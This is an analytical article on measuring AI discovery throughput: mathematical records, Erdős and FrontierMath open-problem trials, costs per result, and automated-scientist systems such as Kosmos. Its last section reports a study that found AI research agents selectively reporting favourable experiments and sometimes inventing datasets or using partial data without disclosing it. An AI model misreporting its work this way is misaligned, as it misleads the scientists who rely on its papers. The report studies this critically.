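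Several stronger or cheaper results followed in 2026:

- Seddas, Shashkov and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Towards Better Codes*, used program search to find seven record-breaking binary codes, which help computers correct errors in transmitted data. The maintainer of the standard tables checked them.
- *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records in Packomania, an online collection of packings, for a total of $28. The whole system was a single Python script.
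- Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the upper bound on that exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size.

A quick check works equally well for records found by other methods. *New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem* (2026) describes records for large networks that someone obtained through an ordinary chatbot in a web browser. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, and others for all the remaining missing orders up to 2000, crediting friends and Claude. Such a matrix contains only 1 and −1, and any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. *New Hadamard matrices* (2026), a mathematician's blog post, mentions colleagues' annoyance at mathematics that consists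 of a single tweet. But the matrix needs no separate proof, because a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly.

The largest step of the year came in October 2026, when OpenAI proved, without program search, that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The step was almost 750 times as large as the one Dupont and colleagues had made two months earlier. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) explains that the proof started from identities for multiplying polynomials, whereas the previous records had refined a technique from 1990. AlphaEvolve had helped to optimize the old technique, but pursuing higher scores within it would not have led AlphaEvolve to the new one.

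### Turning records into a rate

Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as any solution that scores higher than the best known one. The rule is clear, but counting such discoveries can be misleading. A team that publishes one large improvement as ten small ones gets ten records for the same progress. A single object can also improve many entries in a table of records. The seven codes from Seddas and colleagues improve 22 entries after standard modifications, so the count could be 7 or 22.

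A better approach is to fix a list of records in advance, log every improvement with its date and finder, and measure the size of each step. The second autocorrelation inequality, in which mathematicians try to raise a lower bound, shows how much size matters. Its record changed hands three times in about six months in 2025:

| Finder | Old bound | New bound | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.0070 |
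| People | 0.8962 | 0.9015 | 0.0053 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.0595 |

Counting records gives a throughput ratio of 2, while adding up the steps gives more than 12. One inequality is far too little for a general conclusion, but an evaluator could make the same calculation for a list of fifty.

Steps on different problems need a common scale. One option is to divide each step by the typical size of earlier human steps on the same problem. By this standard FunSearch's cap set result looks impressive, since it was the largest improvement to the capacity bound in 20 years. Another option is to divide the step by the gap between the old record and the best proven limit:

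| Record | Old value | New value | Proven limit | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set capacity, FunSearch | 2.2180 | 2.2202 | 2.756 | 0.4% |
| Touching spheres in dimension 11, AlphaEvolve | 592 | 593 | 868 | 0.4% |
| Minimum overlap, AlphaEvolve | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.379005 | 0.2% |
| Minimum overlap, TTT-Discover | 0.380924 | 0.380876 | 0.379005 | 2.5% |
| Matrix exponent, with AlphaEvolve | 2.371339 | 2.371177 | 2 | 0.04% |
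| Matrix exponent, OpenAI's proof | 2.371177 | 2.25 | 2 | 33% |

This scale is less reliable when the known upper limit is poor. The true maximum for spheres in dimension 11 may be close to 593, in which case most of the gap comes from an upper limit that is too high, which AlphaEvolve could not change. The scale is therefore safest for comparing steps on the same problem.

Cost per record varies just as widely. If TTT-Discover needed one $500 run for each of the three inequalities in its main comparison, its two records cost $1,500, or $750 each. The circle-packing script's records cost $2.80 each. Counting evaluations instead of dollars wouldn't make the comparison fairer, since scoring one program can take a fraction of a second or, in AlphaEvolve's case, up to 100 hours of computing.

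Georgiev and colleagues found that they reached a record sooner by running more searches in parallel, but this used more model calls in total and so raised the cost. On the same problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one whose price for text was 15 to 30 times as high. If the calls were equally long, the cheap model cost roughly 7 to 15 times less per record. On a harder problem, however, it did not reach the best constructions.

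These figures leave out people's time, which may well be the largest cost. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours to prepare a typical problem. At $100 an hour, three hours would add $300 to a search whose model calls cost a few dollars. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, describes them spending many months finding the hidden constraints that steered the system towards valid solutions. In the 67-problem study, expert advice in the prompt almost always improved the results, so an evaluator should record who wrote the prompt and how long it took.

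### Neglected records

An old record may stand only because nobody has seriously tried to beat it, as with many of the easier Erdős problems. Tables of packings, codes and networks contain thousands of entries, and the first system to work through such a table can set dozens of records in a week. This is real progress on those entries, but comparing it with the human rate would mostly measure how little effort people had put into them.

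Some evidence suggests that AlphaEvolve's early records were of this kind. FICO, a company that sells optimization software, announced that its conventional solver had beaten AlphaEvolve's results on problems such as spacing points as evenly as possible. FICO has an interest in saying so, but it checked its solutions with Google DeepMind's script, and anyone can repeat the check. Georgiev and colleagues also accept that traditional methods could probably have matched some of their improvements.

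Before counting a record as evidence for a new system, evaluators should give a conventional solver, and a language model without any search, the same budget on the same problem. If either also beats the old record, the result still adds to the field's throughput, but it is stronger evidence that the old record was neglected than that the new system is capable.

Records that are easy to improve also run out. AlphaEvolve's total radius for the 26 circles, 2.635983, was still the best known in October 2026, when *CURIO* (2026) used the problem to compare search methods. By then several other systems had reached the same value. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or surpassing AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems. Matching a record is useful for comparing systems, but it isn't a new result and doesn't count towards throughput. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with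 Automatic Verification* (2026) offers a partial solution, a larger collection of unsolved problems with automatic checkers, which would leave new systems more to discover.

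## Counting open problems solved from fixed lists

Program search doesn't suit most open problems in mathematics, which require a proof of a general statement. For these problems, the natural measure is the share of problems on a fixed list that an AI system can solve. Researchers have to choose the list before the attempts begin and publish the failures along with the successes. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a solved problem was the only success in ten attempts or in ten thousand.

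### Tao's objections to the public evidence

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao observed that most evidence about AI in research mathematics had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". *FrontierMath Erdős* sets out his four objections:

- Companies and users announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate.
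- They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used, so nobody can calculate a cost.
- Mathematicians may have steered the AI system towards the answer, and outsiders can't tell how much without seeing the prompts.
- Part of the solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data. This is called contamination.

The paper's fifth objection is that people seldom try different models on the same problems, which makes it hard to tell which models have the ability or when it first appeared.

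A public list with a fixed budget deals with everything except contamination. Choosing open problems prevents a model from reciting a complete solution, provided the problems really are open. The ten that GPT-5 was said to have solved in October 2025 had already been solved. Even on open problems, a model can still combine published techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes recognizing a favourite trick of his, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's October solutions to two very different problems. He still called the solutions deeply creative. Human mathematicians also achieve a lot by recombining known ideas, so recombination is no reason to exclude a result from the count, but it does make originality hard to judge.

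### Controlled trials

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for proofs in Lean, attempted all 353 Erdős problem statements that people had formalized in a public collection. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. Some statements don't cover a whole problem, however, and *FrontierMath Erdős* traces the nine to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously solved four. For the other three, it settled two of the three possible readings of "density" in Problem 741, two of the three parts of Problem 12, and only a variant of Problem 138. The collection contained whatever people had formalized so far, so the 353 statements weren't chosen for their importance.

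For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Thomas Bloom chose 65 of the 652 problems that his website listed as open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and required that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Some problems became more than one conjecture, which brought the list to 68. Each attempt went as follows:

1. The model received the conjecture as a Lean statement and had to prove either the statement or its negation.
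2. It worked without human help or internet access, but had Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.
3. It could continue until it had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.
4. A separate program accepted the proof only if it proved exactly the original statement and used no extra assumptions.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first scores on 1 September. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. With only two successes, the 3% is imprecise. If the 68 were a random sample of similar problems, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.4% to 10%.

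The score also depends on the model's ability to write its proof in Lean. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while formalizing it.

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various set-ups. It solved five of the 68 at least once:

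| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that if such a set has *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

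Success evidently depended much more on the problem than on luck. If every attempt had the same 3% chance, six successes out of six would practically never happen. Rerunning the same model mostly repeats its failures, and solving much more of the list probably takes a better model or a far larger budget. Progress on a fixed list therefore tends to come in jumps when new models arrive, so multiplying one week's results by 52 would give a meaningless yearly rate.

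Some lists also have a maximum possible score below 100%. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI collection, as a possible "denominator" for AI results. Each of its 50 problems asks for an object that a program can check, such as a graph or an algorithm. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so a perfect system might score only 60% to 90%. The Erdős benchmark mostly avoids this problem because it accepts disproofs.

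A list of solved problems has no such ceiling. In the second round of First Proof, the challenge based on results that mathematicians have proved but not published, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions in a double-blind review. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing submission, though each system alone may have passed on fewer. These successes don't count towards discovery throughput, because people had already found the proofs. But the mathematicians who contributed the problems could report how long their proofs took, which would allow a direct comparison with human time.

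| Trial | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 marked open | 4 apparently new answers | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 difficult conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | The same 68 | 5 | 7% |
| First Proof, second round | 10 that people had solved | 7 | 70% |

These percentages don't form a trend, because the lists differ so much in difficulty. By August 2026 people had been trying AI systems on the problems on Bloom's website for most of a year, so he was choosing from those that remained unsolved. A model that scores 3% on his list may be far better than one that scored 3% on the whole website in 2025.

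### What a solution costs

GPT-6 Astra's two successful attempts in the benchmark run cost $218 and $247. The 66 failed attempts cost up to $300 each, so the run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per result. Across all attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 and got five results, or $44,000 per result. The successful attempts in the table of repeats cost about $4,600 in total, so roughly 98% of the $220,000 was spent on failed attempts.

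The $10,000 figure reflects a correction. OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI calculated the cost of the model's attempts at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Epoch AI later disallowed any solution that had actually cost more than $300, which removed Problem 1 from the benchmark score. Without the correction, the run produced three solutions for about $37,000, or $12,000 each, so the estimate would be similar.

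The further attempts were far less productive than the first run, which had solved three problems. They cost roughly $180,000 and solved only two more, Problems 548 and 571, at about $90,000 each.

Paying one of these average costs would not guarantee a solution to a chosen problem. For example, $10,000 would pay for 33 more attempts at one of the 56 problems that GPT-6 Astra repeatedly failed to solve, but those attempts would probably all fail.

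### OpenAI's ten results and 372 results

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, presented results from an internal version of Astra. The main result on each problem had not improved for at least a decade. The results included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when certain infinite groups can be told apart. Quanta Magazine counts three more Erdős problems among those solved. According to OpenAI, the model produced the mathematical arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalized each argument in Lean.

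OpenAI wrote that the tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total for all ten problems, or about $200 per problem. In a blog post, Willison (2026) read it as up to $2,000 for each, and noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution. Because the ten were a selection, they are strong evidence that AI can solve such problems but don't show how often it does.

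For its October release OpenAI did disclose the number of problems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that it gave the model about 4,000 during the evaluation. The following table combines that total with figures from Leech and colleagues, as of 10 October:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems posed | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a claimed advance | 372 |
| Claimed full solutions | about 234 |
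| Claimed solutions of special cases only | about 100 |
| Manuscripts released | 722 |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs repaired | 14 |
| Complete Lean proofs | about 300 |

Leech and colleagues give the share of results formalized in Lean as 42%. This almost certainly means 42% of manuscripts, not of the 372 problems, because Signal Desk counts 300 formalized results across 719 manuscripts, which is also 42%. By comparison, 42% of 372 would be only 156. Many problems have more than one manuscript, so the share of problems with a Lean proof could be quite different.

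A single wrong sign caused all three withdrawals. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Papers that build on one another can lose several results to one error, which is much less likely with the same number of independent papers. The 17 withdrawals and repairs are about 2% of the manuscripts, which is a minimum because specialists had had only four days to read them.

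The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis made the October batch's theorem about zeros redundant for the zeta function. But the theorem also covers the Dirichlet *L*-functions, a large family of related functions that the Riemann hypothesis does not cover. It should therefore stay in the count, with a note that the November proof supersedes the part about the zeta function.

People seem to have contributed little to most of the solutions beyond choosing the problems. Constantin relays OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The two exceptions to the standard procedure were the result about the zeta function, whose write-up a person edited for readability, and a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Outsiders can check this only in part, because OpenAI published the prompts for just ten of the proofs. A week before the release, a group of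 mathematicians advising OpenAI had issued guidelines asking AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. The group also asked companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, because such testing would let them get ahead of the rest of the field.

A 9% success rate is much lower than the 45% that Leech and colleagues cite from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but a change in the list of problems could easily explain the difference. To use the 4,000 problems as a denominator, evaluators need to know which problems they were and how hard people had tried to solve them.

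One figure suggests that the solved problems were not mainly obscure. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. Even if OpenAI posed all 500, the success rate was 18%, twice the rate for the whole batch. An AI ranking is a weak measure of importance, and it may favour the kind of problem that AI can solve. Still, if famous problems were generally harder for AI, we would expect a lower success rate on them.

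Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results, but he expects some of the ideas to lead to useful work if people come to understand them.

The available costs compare as follows:

| Results | Cost per successful attempt | Cost per result, failures included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on 68 conjectures, one attempt each | $218 and $247 | about $10,000 |
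| GPT-6 Astra on 68 conjectures, all attempts | $47 to $1,384 | about $44,000 |
| OpenAI's ten results | about $200, or up to $2,000 | unknown |
| OpenAI's 372 results | very roughly $100 to $1,000 | $1,000 to $11,000 |

The last figure assumes that failed attempts cost the same as successful ones. It is too low if the model kept working much longer on problems it couldn't solve, as GPT-6 Astra did.

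### The landmark proofs of autumn 2026

The autumn's most famous proofs came from efforts aimed at particular problems, so they are of little use for estimating a success rate. Constantin credits OpenAI's internal model with a September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In November Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, steering the search himself, and published a four-page note with the Lean code. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that in the same month Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes a proof that Anthropic released on 23 November. It settled a question that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP,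 the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. The evidence on how much computing these proofs took is mostly indirect. Leech and colleagues mention earlier work with swarms of 10,000 agents, and infer that October's zeta-function result took far more than the batch's average of three hours of computing. Calculating the computing used per result would require knowing how many other famous problems the companies tried and failed to solve.

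### A human rate from the same list

The list on which AI systems are working can also provide the human comparison:

*yearly solution rate = problems solved in a year ÷ problems open at the start of the year*

If people solve five of 250 open problems in a year, the rate is 2% a year. A list used to measure the historical human rate has to include problems that people have since solved. Bloom's 68 conjectures can't provide that rate on their own, because he chose only conjectures that nobody had solved, so the measured rate would be zero.

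It is also important to separate problems by how much attention they have received. Suppose, as an invented example, that a list contains 100 famous problems and 500 neglected ones:

| | Famous | Neglected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Human solutions in a year | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| AI solutions in a year | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| Throughput ratio | 1 | 10 | 7.4 |

The overall ratio of 7.4 comes almost entirely from problems that people had ignored. AI systems solve the famous ones only about as fast as people do. An evaluator could estimate how much attention each problem had received by counting the papers about it before a cut-off date. Erdős's prizes also give some indication, since he set them according to how difficult or important he thought a problem was.

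The rate at which humans solve Erdős problems depends greatly on the period measured. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, or 67 a year. With about 700 open, that is nearly 10% a year.

A longer period gives a much lower rate. In August 2026 the website listed 1,217 problems, 565 of them solved. People probably solved about 500 of those, since Scientific American reports that AI's early contributions were mostly literature searches. If Erdős posed the average problem around 1970, that implies a human rate of about 1% a year.

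The tenfold difference is probably due largely to the website Bloom started in 2023, which helped people find old solutions and drew attention to forgotten problems. The higher rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast people solve well-known problems, and 1% is a more sensible starting point for Bloom's difficult list.

At 1% a year, people would solve one of the 68 conjectures about every 18 months. To compare this with AI, we need to add back similar problems that AI had already solved when Bloom made his selection. According to Epoch AI, he estimated there were roughly three to five. A list from August 2025 would then have had about 72 conjectures. AI systems had solved eight to ten of them by 1 September 2026, while people would have solved about 0.7 in a year at the long-run rate. The ratio of AI to human throughput is therefore 11 to 14.

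The ratio of the AI solving rate to the human rate is very uncertain. If people solve 3% of well-known problems a year because they work harder on them, the ratio falls to about 4. If the difficulty of these problems lowers the human rate to 0.3%, the ratio rises to about 40. AI systems have the higher rate across that range, and these figures predate OpenAI's October release.

AI systems may also cost less per solution. At 0.7 solutions a year, people would match GPT-6 Astra's $44,000 per result only if they spent no more than about $30,000 a year on the whole list, which is less than a third of a researcher's salary of $100,000. They almost certainly spend more, because the list includes some of the best-known problems in combinatorics and number theory. However, the comparison leaves out the partial results and new methods that mathematicians' unsuccessful attempts often produce.

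### Are AI systems superhuman at open problems?

The comparison on Bloom's list gives some support to the argument in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2 December 2026) that frontier AI systems have recently become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. The post points to dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved in the preceding few months, and to the Riemann hypothesis in particular.

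Dozens of solved problems are weak evidence of how fast AI systems make discoveries compared with mathematicians. The count leaves out the problems that AI systems failed to solve and the number that people would have solved in the same months. It also combines problems that AI systems solved on their own with problems they helped mathematicians solve, so some of the credit belongs to the mathematicians. The total also depends heavily on what counts as solved. A count in the dozens, for example, is far below the roughly 234 full solutions that OpenAI alone claimed in October.

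Whether AI is "superhuman" at solving open problems also depends on the definition. If it means solving more problems from a given list per year than the whole human community does, Bloom's list offers evidence that AI is superhuman, though the results are few and the human rate is uncertain. If it means being able to solve most problems that defeat people, the September results were clearly evidence against it, since GPT-6 Astra failed on 63 of 68 conjectures despite repeated attempts at most of them. The October release greatly increased the number of solutions, but there was still no claimed advance on about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI posed to the model.

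### Adding up the ages of problems

Adding up how long the problems had been open is another way to make the results sound comparable with human work, but it is a poor measure of discovery. Herbst describes the results up to November this way, as "Twenty-six thousand years of waiting, answered or claimed in nineteen months."

Many problems are open at the same time, so their combined years open grow faster than calendar time. The 652 open problems on Bloom's website together add 652 years every calendar year, or more than 1,000 in nineteen months. The total for solved problems also depends on how people divide up the questions. If someone splits a forty-year-old problem into two parts and an AI system solves both, the total rises by eighty years instead of forty.

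The number of years a problem stayed open also doesn't measure the effort spent on it, because people had hardly tried many of the old problems. Treating the total number of years as human-equivalent time means assuming that somebody worked on every problem in every year.

People also solve problems that have been open for a long time. If they solved 67 Erdős problems a year with an average age of fifty years, the problems solved each year would have been open for a combined 3,350 years. It would be more useful to compare the median age of the problems that AI systems solve with the median age of those that people solve from the same list. That would at least show whether AI systems are solving older problems than people are.

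## Counting findings from automated-scientist systems

Automated-scientist systems generate hypotheses, test them by experiment or analysis, and write up the results with little human help. Mathematicians can agree on a list of open problems before an AI system starts work, but most other sciences have no such list, so these systems usually propose the claims they are later credited with. Their developers count whatever the system produces, which may be papers, hypotheses confirmed in a laboratory or individual statements. These units differ so much in size and reliability that adding them together makes no sense.

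### Where people still act

A research project has roughly six steps, and people still have a part in most of them:

| Step | What the software does | What people usually still do |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Suggests topics within a field | Choose the field and goal, and prepare the data |
| Literature | Finds and reads papers | Look for earlier work it missed |
| Hypothesis | Proposes and ranks explanations | Decide which ones deserve laboratory time |
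| Experiment or analysis | Writes and runs code | Carry out physical experiments |
| Report | Drafts the text and figures | Select reports, and sometimes edit them |
| Review | Scores its own drafts, in some systems | Judge whether the claims are correct, new and important |

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) compares seven systems. Only the first version of AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, automates every step from hypothesis to review. Two others, Carl and Zochi, need human experts to approve the work at three checkpoints.

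A system that runs for hours without help can still depend heavily on what people do before and after the run. A scientist gives Kosmos, the agent system that works on one dataset for up to 12 hours, a research objective and a cleaned dataset. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten analyses and literature searches, summarizes them in a shared record, and uses that record to plan the next cycle. *Kosmos* reports that the findings changed depending on how the data were prepared and how the objective was worded.

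People also shaped some of the seven discoveries highlighted for Kosmos. For one about the order of events in Alzheimer's disease, the researchers preferred Kosmos's account after 8 cycles to its account after 35, so they wrote new titles and summaries based on the earlier account and had the system produce a final report from them. For another, about heart scarring, the instructions named the statistical software to use. Both findings count as assisted rather than automated, though the interventions don't make them wrong.

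Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) predict in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that people will continue to frame the questions and recognize which results matter. This division of work may not last, but it fits most of the systems built so far.

### Papers

Sakana's AI Scientist produces a complete machine-learning paper for about $15. In 2025, Sakana submitted three papers written by the system's second version to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, with the organizers' agreement. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned.

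Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger number of generated ones, so one in three is not the system's success rate. Workshops also accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conferences do. Luo and colleagues mention a paper by Zochi that the main ACL conference on language technology accepted in 2025, but Zochi relies on human checkpoints.

*AI for Auto-Research* reports that the FARS system ran continuously for 228 hours, used 11.4 billion tokens and produced 100 papers. That is one paper every 2.3 hours, or more than 3,800 a year at the same pace. In the throughput formula, these papers count only as claimed results. Calculating how many verified new results FARS produces requires knowing what share of the 100 would survive checking and what share of those are new. The same review concludes that end-to-end systems do not yet consistently meet the standards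 of major conferences.

Checking the 100 papers FARS produced would take longer than the 228 hours it ran. If three referees spent three hours each on every paper, they would need 900 hours in total, about four times as long. An evaluator could instead draw 20 of the papers at random and have experts repeat the analyses. If 5 of the 20 held up and were new, the estimate would be about 25 such results in 228 hours, with a wide margin of error.

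### Hypotheses confirmed in the laboratory

Robin, a predecessor of Kosmos, looks for new uses of drugs. Its developers reported in 2025 that it had proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Robin suggested drugs that might do this, people tested them on cells, and Robin analysed the data and suggested the next round. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma. The experiments confirmed an effect on cells in a dish, so the result counts as one supported drug candidate, not a treatment.

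Google's AI co-scientist generates hypotheses and compares them with each other, but it doesn't carry out or analyse experiments. In 2025, Google reported laboratory support for its hypotheses in three areas. Some of the drugs it proposed for a form of leukaemia inhibited tumour cells, and tests on miniature liver tissue supported some of its proposed targets for liver scarring. It also proposed an explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, which a team in London had already confirmed in experiments but had not yet published. This is good evidence that the co-scientist can produce a correct hypothesis, but the hypothesis added nothing to what the team knew.

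Laboratory confirmation is a much stronger standard than a finished manuscript, but a few confirmed cases don't give a success rate without the number of hypotheses tested. Testing only the most plausible hypotheses raises the rate, as filtering does for designed proteins, and if a specialist picks them, part of the success is due to the specialist's judgement.

### Statements and discoveries from Kosmos

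To measure Kosmos's accuracy, its developers took 102 statements from three reports. Scientists then tried to reproduce each one or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They judged 79.4% accurate. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
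| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| **All** | **81 of 102** | **79.4%** |

Kosmos's interpretations are the least reliable part of its output, and they are what would normally count as a discovery. The sample included only 19 of them, so the true share that are accurate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The developers think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

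A single claim is too small a unit for counting discoveries, because each account of a discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 of them. At the average accuracy, about five of those claims are wrong. If errors were independent, only about 0.3% of accounts would have none. Some errors don't affect an account's conclusion, but the reader has to work out which ones do.

The seven highlighted discoveries are a more natural unit, although their number also depends on the definition. Besides the three that reproduce existing findings, the developers describe four as novel contributions to the literature, but their paper sorts those four more finely:

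- Two add new support to existing findings.
- One is a new method of analysis, the one applied to Alzheimer's data.
- One is a finding that the scientists who collected the data had not made.

That last finding concerns nerve cells in a part of the brain where Alzheimer's disease tends to begin. As mice age, these cells make less of certain proteins that keep a chemical signal hidden inside the cell membrane. Exposing the signal could lead immune cells to destroy the nerve cells. The developers found the same decline in a second mouse dataset and a similar one in human data. They were still testing the finding in the laboratory when they published in November 2025.

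Kosmos therefore contributed one, two or four novel results, depending on the standard. The heart finding, one of the two that add support, is also hard to credit to Kosmos alone, because a human team had analysed the same data for a paper in preparation and had also ranked the protein SOD2 first. Each analysis found 32 significant proteins, and 31 of them were the same. Kosmos evidently did the analysis well, but an evaluator who credits it with the finding should credit the human team too.

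### Six months of research in a day

The developers' best-known claim is that one Kosmos run does the equivalent of about six months of a scientist's work. This estimate of human-equivalent time comes mainly from asking experts, unlike the billion years of doctoral work attributed to AlphaFold.

According to the announcement of *Kosmos*, early users gave the system an objective, received its results and then estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. Estimates from seven scientists averaged 6.14 months for a 20-cycle run. They varied a lot, and a 95% confidence interval for the average is about 3.8 to 8.4 months. At least ten of Kosmos's evaluators are also authors of the paper, so the evaluations were not fully independent.

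The developers were sceptical of the figure themselves and made a second estimate from the amount of work in a run. They assumed that a person takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do one analysis:

*1,500 papers × 0.25 hours + 166 analyses × 2 hours = 707 hours*

That is 4.1 months of work at 174 hours a month. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a person would do everything Kosmos did. A specialist already knows much of the literature and would skip many unpromising analyses. Someone who read 150 papers and did half the analyses would need about 200 hours, or 1.2 months.

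As a third check, the developers say that each of the three reproduced findings originally took people about four months. This is better evidence because it concerns work that people actually did, but the developers don't know what fraction of those months the scientists spent on each finding.

None of these estimates subtracts the work behind wrong claims or the time needed to find them. A typical report contains three or four accounts of discoveries, with about 88 claims in total. The developers assume that an analysis takes two hours. If checking a claim takes as long, checking the whole report takes about a month of full-time work.

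| | Survey of users | Count of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 6.1 months | 4.1 months |
| Without inaccurate statements | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| After a month of checking | 3.9 months | 2.3 months |

The second row assumes that wrong statements represent as much work as correct ones. If the value of a report lies in its interpretations, 57.9% is the more relevant accuracy, and the estimates in that row fall to 3.6 and 2.4 months. Repeated runs can reduce the saving further, and the developers say they often run Kosmos several times on the same objective because it sometimes pursues irrelevant findings. If a scientist had to check three reports to get one useful one, the net saving would be 1.9 months based on the survey and about a week based on the count of tasks.

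Saving even two months is impressive for a run that cost $200 at launch. But the savings are in analyzing data that people had already collected, and that analysis can be a small part of a biology project.

Users' estimates of human-equivalent time also can't simply be summed across runs. In the survey, the estimates roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, from about three months to about six. Four 5-cycle runs use as many cycles as one 20-cycle run, but summing their estimates would give twelve months, twice the estimate for the longer run. In practice, the short runs would repeat much of one another's work. For the same reason, a developer who multiplied six months by a thousand runs would get a figure with little meaning.

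Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos, later wrote in a description of its partnership with NVIDIA that the system can complete six months of research in a day "with 80% reproducibility". The company did not mention that the six-month figure came from seven users' estimates. It also described the 79.4% accuracy for all statements as reproducibility, which the study measured only for data analyses.

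A fairer test would give the same dataset and question to Kosmos and to several scientists who had not seen the answer, record the hours each scientist worked, and have outsiders grade all the reports together. Developers probably ask for estimates instead because this test would cost months of salaries.

### Flaws that a finished paper hides

A paper can pass review even if the system that wrote it chose its results badly. Luo and colleagues tested for this in Agent Laboratory and the second version of AI Scientist. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training and looked for four faults. In the task, a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes.

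The clearest problem was selective reporting. Both systems choose which experiments to write up using a process that has access to the test scores, and both favour experiments with high test scores, even if those experiments did poorly on the training or validation data. Suppose a system tries 20 variants of a method, all with a true accuracy of 70%, on a test set of 1,000 examples. Chance alone typically moves each score by about 1.4 percentage points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score nearly 3 points above its true accuracy, and the paper will report an improvement that doesn't exist.

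The systems also sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the papers they wrote. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately chose metrics that made its results look better. The systems tended to choose benchmarks on which earlier methods had done well, or took the first few on the list.

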